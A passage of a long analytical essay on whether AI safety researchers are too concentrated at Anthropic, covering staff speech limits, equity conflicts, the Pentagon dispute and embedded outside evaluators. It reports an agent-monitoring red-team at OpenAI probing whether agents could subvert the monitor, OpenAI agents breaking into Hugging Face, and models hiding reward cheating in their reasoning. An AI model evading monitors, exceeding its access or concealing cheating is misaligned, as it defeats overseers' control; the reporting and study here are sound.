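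Karnofsky compares this with a campaign for cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he co-founded, paid for advocates to ask grocers and fast-food companies to sell no other kind. Ten protesters might be enough to win a promise, because changing suppliers was fairly cheap and the bad publicity was unpleasant. Once some companies had agreed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky estimated that companies kept about 50 percent of their promises, maybe more.

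The egg campaign is good evidence that companies will copy a cheap measure under pressure. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's strategy, because the advocates didn't have to run a supermarket to succeed, whereas Anthropic competes with the labs it hopes to influence. Checking where a grocer buys its eggs is also much easier than checking how a lab trains its models.

Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse are a better example, because they take too much work for a lab to build just for show. Anthropic says some other companies have since built similar ones. OpenAI introduced comparable protections in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, but its own framework already called for safeguards at that level of danger, so it might have built them anyway.

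The argument about hiring also creates a problem for dispersal. A careless lab has a reason to improve if safety researchers refuse to work there. If some take jobs there, as Shlegeris suggests, the lab gets their expertise without having to improve first. Losing this incentive probably matters less at a company like xAI, which for a long time didn't seem to mind having only two or three safety researchers.

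### Did competition spread faster?

Anthropic's critics think the "race to the top" has mostly made AI labs compete harder. As Wiblin summarises their worry, Anthropic pushes others to go faster by staying at the frontier, and this may cancel out some or all of the good its research does.

Products seem to spread faster than precautions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google announced a competitor about ten weeks later. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and both Google and OpenAI had shown something similar within about three months. Google DeepMind published its safety framework eight months after Anthropic published its own. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rivals were surely working on these products already. But they may also have been working on safety frameworks, in which case Anthropic deserves less credit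 for the ones they published.

Karnofsky replied that too many companies want to race, regardless of what Anthropic does. He thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who worries about AI stayed away from the industry. Wiblin asked whether competitors might feel less pressure if Anthropic dropped out, and Karnofsky thought most of the effect of its leaving would come from fewer people working on the technology.

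If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic has done little harm by competing. But a rival that doesn't believe in the risks also has little reason to copy a safety measure unless it imposes very little burden or somebody is watching. Karnofsky accepts this, so he emphasizes reducing that burden. He thinks voluntary measures can't bring the risk down to a low level without government policy.

Safety promises that demand large sacrifices from labs have held up poorly. The most demanding one, the promise to pause, was optional from the start, because METR suggested in its original 2023 proposal that companies leave themselves a way to continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead. Anthropic had such a clause in its policy before it dropped the promise altogether.

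### Which practices need someone inside?

A lab can adopt a practice without an experienced insider if the practice requires few resources and outsiders can see whether the lab is following it. Examples include publishing a framework and releasing a safety report with each model. Governments can set a deadline, and journalists can embarrass a company that misses it. The first versions may be poor, as xAI's was, but outsiders can at least read and criticize them.

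Filters against weapons misuse are harder for a lab to adopt because it needs its own staff to build and maintain them. Outsiders can still check whether the filters work by trying to get past them, as AI Lab Watch did when it asked Grok 4 about sarin.

Insiders matter most when outsiders can't see a mistake and the lab could take it for progress. Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning is the clearest case. Someone has to check what each training run rewards and know that a model may be cheating just as much even if its reasoning mentions cheating less.

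That person doesn't have to come from a rival lab. Dragan was already at Google when working on the joint paper. A recruit is more useful when the knowledge is new to the lab and hard to write down. Even then, Singh and Agrawal's results suggest that the lab should have the recruit work closely with several colleagues, because the rest of the company won't otherwise learn much.

Adopting a safety practice takes far fewer people than inventing it. Under the critical-mass curve in the earlier calculation, concentration removed nearly twice as much risk when the other labs absorbed half of the big team's work as when they absorbed a quarter. A few good people at each of those labs might be enough to raise the share from a quarter to half.

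## What goes wrong if one company employs most of the field?

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. When he explained the move, he acknowledged that the company might already be taking too much of the AI safety community's talent. People who work together may start to think alike, and they may hesitate to criticise their employer. Jobs at Anthropic may carry too much status, and some of its researchers might do more good elsewhere. Anything that damages the company would also damage a large part of the field.

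Carlsmith wrote that he was mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration. He thought this job suited him unusually well and that he could do it notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else. He also saw some benefit in having more colleagues with the same focus. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how one works. He still wasn't sure he had made the right decision.

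On the diminishing-returns curve, a new researcher did about 1.4 times as much good at DeepMind as at Anthropic. Someone with the right background for a rare job at Anthropic could easily make up that difference. But Anthropic has many jobs that suit alignment researchers, so many people could reason as Carlsmith did, and each would add only slightly to the problem.

Carlsmith feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he says in his footnotes that a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would presumably be making other labs safer. He therefore counts the concentration of talent among the arguments that Anthropic does more harm than good, though he thinks Anthropic does more good on balance.

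### What can staff say about their employer?

Carlsmith settled the rules on public writing before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, such as the document that describes how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated about planned AI pieces. If he can't write what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

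These terms allow very alarming opinions. Carlsmith showed his announcement to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. In it, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead publicly admitted that the company has no clear solution for aligning such systems, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

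But the approval rule covers what researchers write about their own work, which is what outsiders most need to hear about from insiders. A researcher can say without permission that AI might kill everyone, but would probably need approval to say that Anthropic rushed a particular test. Carlsmith also expected softer limits, including social pressure, confidential information and being busy, and he doesn't consider it his duty to object in public whenever he disagrees with the company. One reader pointed out that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views on the danger, yet those views don't seem to guide the company's lobbying.

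People who leave can be blunter. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 and said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September reached far more people, with over 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) credited the post with bringing AI risk to public attention.

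Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, on the team that does pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. So the public got a general warning about the industry but very little new information about what happens inside Anthropic. Axios thought the departure was particularly striking because people regard Anthropic as the cautious lab, and a similar post from someone leaving xAI might well have attracted less attention.

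Every lab restricts what its staff can reveal, and OpenAI has fired safety researchers in a dispute over this. Concentration puts more of the knowledgeable people under one company's rules. If alignment researchers were spread evenly over four labs, three quarters of them could judge any one lab as outsiders. If Anthropic employs about 55 percent of the best people in effective altruism's safety wing, as a rough estimate suggests, fewer than half of them can judge Anthropic as outsiders.

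### Shares, and the charities they pay for

Frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. A safety researcher who persuades the company to delay a product may therefore lose money, and one who persuades it to stop competing altogether could lose a fortune.

When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable with this, he replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to be able to donate more, and he also mentioned his own security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He was trying to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value.

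Another Anthropic employee said the value of the shares hardly affected their decisions. They couldn't remember thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them, and the employee agreed this was a risk. They thought other pressures on their judgement were much stronger, such as their social circle, a stable high-status job and feeling in the know. This is one person's introspection, but it is some of the only direct evidence on Carlsmith's worry about status. It suggests that cash salaries would solve only part of the problem.

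Carlsmith discussed several ways to reduce the conflict, including paying everyone in cash and paying only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If safety staff gave up their shares without extra cash in return, they would earn much less than the people making models more capable, and good researchers who care about money might switch to capabilities work. One commenter thought shares can make a cautious employee more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues can see that the employee would lose money too.

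Outside the company, owning nothing is probably more convincing. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, meaning become his to keep, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. (He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies.)

Many employees plan to give away much of the money, and one described a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares. According to another comment, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

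Pledging shares to charity removes much of the selfish motive but may leave the conflict of interest as strong as before. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $10 million and pledges half. The employee keeps $5 million, and charities get $5 million from the employee and $15 million in matching donations from Anthropic. If the match is also in shares and the price then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. Someone who joined Anthropic to do good might care more about the charities' loss.

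The donations could also deter critics who have never worked at Anthropic. Many AI safety groups depend on a few large donors. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, a group that criticises the company could offend the people who pay its salaries and might also reduce the value of the shares they plan to give. One employee described the donation arrangements made by late 2025 as very substantial but largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell which groups will depend on this money.

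A group can protect itself by having several unrelated funders and publishing who they are. Donors can help by giving shares early to a charitable fund that sells them, so the money no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. But the donors may still advise the fund on where to give. Anthropic's plan to go public should make selling easier, and it will also make many people rich at about the same time.

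Staff at any lab that pays in shares have a version of this conflict. But a researcher or donor with OpenAI shares has no financial reason to discourage criticism of Anthropic. When most of a field's researchers and a growing part of its donations depend on one company's share price, fewer people can criticise that company without losing money.

### Staying ahead for safety's sake

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he explains how well-meaning people could end up accelerating a race they consider dangerous.

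Zarkesh believes that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on a safety principle, because falling behind would leave the future to somebody worse. It disturbed him that Anthropic needed such a strong case before it would do anything that risked falling behind.

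He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually its people came to think pushing forward was desirable. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of the letter, that Zarkesh also blames competition for the weakened promise to pause. He argues that Anthropic's progress put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and may have helped Chinese labs, which can train on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

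Anthropic's strategy could have changed in the same way for ordinary commercial reasons, since the company gained investors and customers over the same years. But Zarkesh's first job there fits his argument quite well. He worked on models that operate a computer, which Anthropic released the month he joined and its rivals soon matched. Karnofsky would answer that those rivals wanted to race anyway.

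Zarkesh says he saw how much the company had shaped his judgement only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Biases are hard to see when everyone around you is clever and kind and shares them. He may have exchanged one set of like-minded people for another. But Coxon, who worked there much more briefly, gave Axios a similar account. He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

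One of Zarkesh's examples is OpenAI's publication of figures on how well its models predict text. He worried that Anthropic would treat this as a competitive move when it might be a sincere attempt to cooperate. In early December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on a closely related measure and offered to collaborate, though he argued that the measure was easy to game. Kaplan wasn't replying to Zarkesh, but his offer is a small piece of evidence against Zarkesh's prediction. Anthropic had also said, before either man's criticism became widely known, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as PBS reported in September. Zarkesh would presumably object that this commitment depends on how often Anthropic decides the two are in tension.

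People at any lab can convince themselves that theirs ought to win. OpenAI's founders, for example, believed they would build AI more responsibly than Google. Concentrating researchers at one lab makes this belief more persuasive. Each careful researcher who joins Anthropic makes it a little more plausible that Anthropic should lead, and also leaves one fewer careful person at the other labs, which makes those labs look more frightening.

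Concentration also makes mistakes harder to catch, because colleagues who share the same biases add little to one another's judgement. Anthropic's staff do disagree among themselves, though. Carlsmith had written down many of his views before he joined, and planned to stay in touch with people who see things differently. That seems sensible, but a researcher who joins at 24 may have no earlier views to compare their current ones with.

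### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Suppose each of four labs has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of a disaster that ends its safety work. If all the researchers are at one lab, the field has a 10 percent chance of losing everyone. If they are spread evenly, it has a 34 percent chance of losing at least a quarter of them, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them all. The average loss is 10 percent either way. Spreading out helps because a field can recover much more easily from losing a quarter of its teams than from losing all of them. It helps less if the same disaster, such as a market crash, would hit every lab.

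Anthropic had a shock of this kind in 2026. It refused to let the US military use Claude without limits because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Defence contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts while the label is in force.

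The government had issued its two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation unlawful, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation stands until it does.

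The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. Such design work is uncomfortably close to Carlsmith's job. A company that works hard on what its model will and won't do gives a government more reason to worry about who decides, so the lab with the most alignment researchers may be the most likely to have this kind of dispute.

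So far the damage looks limited. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the label, it said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk. Anthropic was still planning to spend enormous sums on computing in October, and nothing suggests that its alignment researchers had to stop work.

The effect on the military was larger. The Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through the Maven system, but by October it had moved to other companies' models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Any implementation work that Anthropic's staff had done on Claude no longer made one of the most dangerous uses of AI safer. The safety of that system now depends partly on people at other labs, which is a good reason for some alignment researchers to work there.

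Employees of Google and OpenAI also defended Anthropic in an open letter in February. The letter, quoted in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026), accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. It didn't prevent the designation, but nobody could have written it if everyone with such views had already moved to Anthropic.

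### Renting from rivals

Anthropic also rents computers from Google and SpaceX, which own competing labs, and its own planned data centres will take years to build. If a supplier ended a contract, Anthropic would probably give paying customers priority on the remaining computers, and its safety researchers might lose theirs early.

The two weaknesses could combine. Google and SpaceX both sell to the Pentagon. The current designation restricts how contractors use Claude on defence work but doesn't stop them from renting computers to Anthropic. A government that wanted to hurt the company more could try to make them choose between doing business with Anthropic and selling to the Pentagon.

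Even then, the researchers would be able to work. Leike found a new employer the month he left OpenAI, and other labs would compete to hire Anthropic's people. But the field would lose months of work, access to Claude's unreleased versions and any knowledge nobody had written down. Moving would also be harder if the other labs had no safety teams.

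## Can researchers outside the labs serve several labs at once?

Alignment researchers can work with several labs without being employed by any of them. An outside evaluator such as METR can study one lab's models in July and another's in October, and a non-profit such as Redwood Research can develop safety methods for any lab that wants them. If one company collapsed or shut these groups out, they could still work with the others.

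Mark Xu thought choosing between a lab and an outside organisation probably matters more than choosing between labs. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu advised people to think hard about how a lab job might affect their later careers. If AI caused a disaster that humanity survived, or the public turned against the companies, people might see anyone who had worked at a lab as "corrupted". Xu compared this with joining an oil company to cut its emissions, which some climate campaigners would still hold against you.

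A reader asked for evidence and offered three counterexamples. Paul Christiano left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center and later led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the British institute after working at OpenAI and two Google labs. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then founded METR. Xu replied that the warning was about the future, and that nobody on a safety team had that reputation yet. The three examples come from before any disaster, so they don't show how people would feel after one.

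Outside organisations seem to benefit from hiring people who have worked at the labs. If everyone who worried about AI had refused lab jobs, METR and the British institute would have had to find leaders who knew much less about how labs train and test their models.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The 2026 test of OpenAI's agent monitoring shows how much outsiders can do at a lab that lets them in. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood describe the access they had. From 21 July to 11 August, they could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation, as well as the instructions and settings of the monitor, an AI model that reviews what the agents do and flags anything suspicious for a human. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

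The visitors had deep access, but OpenAI set the conditions. They had to use OpenAI's devices, leave them in the building and accept an escort, according to Constantin (2026), *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*. OpenAI also redacted some details from the published account.

The main product was a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. It estimated how much of the agents' work the system covered and considered whether an agent could disable or subvert it. Rein and Kaufman found several new vulnerabilities, besides the lack of monitoring during reinforcement learning. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

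OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its strongest models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, beginning with probes that read activity inside the model and a second model that reviews its behaviour. Staff respond to what these layers find.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the visitors. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on 21 July and left out changes that were already under way. Constantin reports that OpenAI's staff had spotted at least one of the problems before the review began. Still, two people found new weaknesses in three weeks at a company that, by Olson's count, had about 200 safety staff. One more employee would probably not have done as well, partly because OpenAI's own engineers had built the system and had other work to do.

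OpenAI gave a different group much less time that summer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR staff members, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they spent six days on site. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first set of data was too limited. An employee investigating the same incident could have asked for more data the next day.

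### Auditors with a desk at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Fortune described this access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to the staff who make them. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents.

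In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had employee-like access, its first such announcement. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a large change from 2025, when METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents, written answers and interviews.

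Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That will be hard to arrange. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in those businesses believing AI is safe.

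Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

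That's a reasonable motive for a company that says it wants to slow the race. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and did so. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see, and researchers at other labs get little they can use.

OpenAI followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of this pledge, because each assessor gets only the access its assessment needs.

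The details are better than that suggests. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

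### Does visiting four labs do four times the good?

METR already works with several labs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR worked closely with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to produce a major report on the risk from labs' internal AI systems. For one part of the report, a tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic.

But a visitor can work at only one lab at a time. Suppose an evaluator divides a year equally between four labs and is as productive as an employee at each. Each lab gets three months of work, for a total of one year, the same as one lab would get from an employee. If half of an employee's work also helps the other three labs, as in the earlier calculation, the employee contributes more than the evaluator, the equivalent of two and a half years.

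To beat that, evaluators need to do something better than employees can. They might notice what insiders have stopped seeing, as Rein and Kaufman apparently did, or use what they learn at one lab when they work with the next. Confidentiality limits the second advantage. An evaluator who sees a clever safeguard at Anthropic can't simply describe it to OpenAI, though they would still know that it exists.

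Tests are much easier to reuse. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may take months to build, but an evaluator can then run it on every lab's models. The UK AI Security Institute works partly this way. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK institute has also tested Google DeepMind's models. Its roughly 50 technical staff don't have to split into a separate team for each company.

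Embedding takes many more people. Six people at each of four labs would be 24, and METR had only about 31 technical staff in 2025. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can now afford to grow, but it will have to hire many of the new staff from the same small field that the labs hire from.

### What outsiders lack

Evaluators can work inside a lab only if it invites them. OpenAI chose the dates of Rein and Kaufman's visit, and Anthropic could end its "permanent" access, just as it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see. The labs that most need checking may never invite anyone. xAI isn't among the four companies that worked with METR on the report about internal systems. Anyone could use Grok 4, so outsiders could still test it for dangerous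 answers, but they would need xAI's permission to examine its training.

Outsiders also have far fewer chips than the labs. METR's $71 million is about one eight-thousandth of the $567 billion that Anthropic may spend on computing. The sums cover different periods, and METR doesn't aim to train a frontier model, but an evaluator who wants to run large experiments will usually have to use the lab's computers.

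Outsiders also have no vote on whether to release a model, but this is less of a disadvantage than it seems because most safety staff at the labs don't have one either. If the lab doesn't redact the supporting evidence, an outsider can at least publish an objection without risking a salary or shares.

Finally, a lab can accept a report and do nothing about it. OpenAI says it acted on this one. It has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again, which would give METR a chance to check that claim.

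### Why Joe Benton left for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. Two weeks later, when he was about to join METR, he explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton believes competition pushes every frontier lab to invest too little in safety. He doesn't single out Anthropic as worse than the others, but thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

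Benton would count it as a win if AI progress continued at today's pace instead of speeding up. He is optimistic that people can build the technical means to manage this, but doubts the political will can emerge while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible, which would change every company's incentives. He also wants companies to report more incidents and near misses, and to meet minimum standards for their safety frameworks.

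This argument can hold even if Benton does no better research at METR than at Anthropic. On the diminishing-returns curve, a lab that loses one person from a team of 40 gives up a little more than half a percentage point of risk reduction. Even a small improvement in how governments treat every lab could be worth more. But his argument depends on the public seeing more, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's first report from inside.

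### Should safety researchers refuse to work at any lab?

Benton wrote that many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that they should stop.

One of Ellen's reasons is that safety work speeds up development, as critics say of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Research on a dangerous capability can also inspire a colleague to build it. Ellen doubts that safety methods can catch up with systems that other engineers keep making more complicated. A company can also tell its safety researchers to work on something else or be fired. Long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder for them to notice when their work has stopped being about safety.

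Safety teams also lend credibility to the labs. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen therefore objected to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours listing jobs at labs. Someone at 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. One of Ellen's readers wondered whether the organisation's reputation for wanting people to do good makes the labs it recommends look better.

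Another commenter made the usual argument for taking the job, which is that if you turn it down, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety, and will still advertise its safety team almost as effectively. The commenter added that colleagues influence one another, so a company that keeps hearing persuasive warnings from its staff will take them more seriously. The commenter even favoured taking jobs in capabilities research, since colleagues can dismiss a warning from "an AI safety person" more easily than one from an engineer. Jacob Coxon's resignation lends some support to this, because he trained models and his warning reached an enormous audience.

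Ellen answered that this treats a collective choice as an individual one. Ellen argued that if career advisers and the wider community stopped endorsing lab jobs, everyone would see that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. Ellen would rather that "less talented sketchy-looking people" took the jobs. But one person's refusal has very little effect, and nobody has shown that enough others would refuse too.

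The argument about replacements is more convincing at some labs than at others. Anthropic attracts many worried and capable applicants, so whoever takes a job there in your place will probably worry about AI nearly as much as you do, and your joining or leaving makes little difference. At xAI the safety team stayed tiny, so if you didn't take a job there, perhaps nobody would. The argument is therefore strongest at the careless labs, where relatively few safety researchers want to work.

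In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why he works on AI. He argues that developers can change the chance of disaster through how they train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. If that's right, careful people at a lab can lower the risk. But he adds that the risk also depends on the societies that govern AI, and some of the same people might influence those societies more from outside the labs.

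Some of Ellen's objections also apply to researchers outside the labs. Labs can use a non-profit's published safety research to improve their products, and an evaluator can lend them credibility. Anthropic looks more trustworthy as soon as it announces that METR has a team in its offices, whatever METR later finds or is able to publish.

### Someone has to read the report

Outsiders can't do most implementation work. Rein and Kaufman found a vulnerability in OpenAI's monitor, but they needed insiders to explain what they were looking at. OpenAI's own engineers had to fix the vulnerability, and they will have to keep the fix working as the system changes. A lab with no alignment researchers could publish a framework or run a free testing tool, but it would struggle to act on a 61-page report about its own systems.

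Outside researchers also need lab employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says it was over how he communicated with METR, may make others more cautious. OpenAI's new rule on confirming what employees say could help by making clear what Apollo may publish, or it could lead staff to say less.

The people who receive the work don't all have to be alignment researchers. Some of Rein and Kaufman's interviewees worked in security, and every lab has security engineers, who know how to close a gap once someone has shown it to them. But they are less likely to see why it matters that a model might be hiding its goals, or to insist on a fix that delays a training run. A lab needs a few people who will do both, and the ten insiders Shlegeris imagined might be enough.
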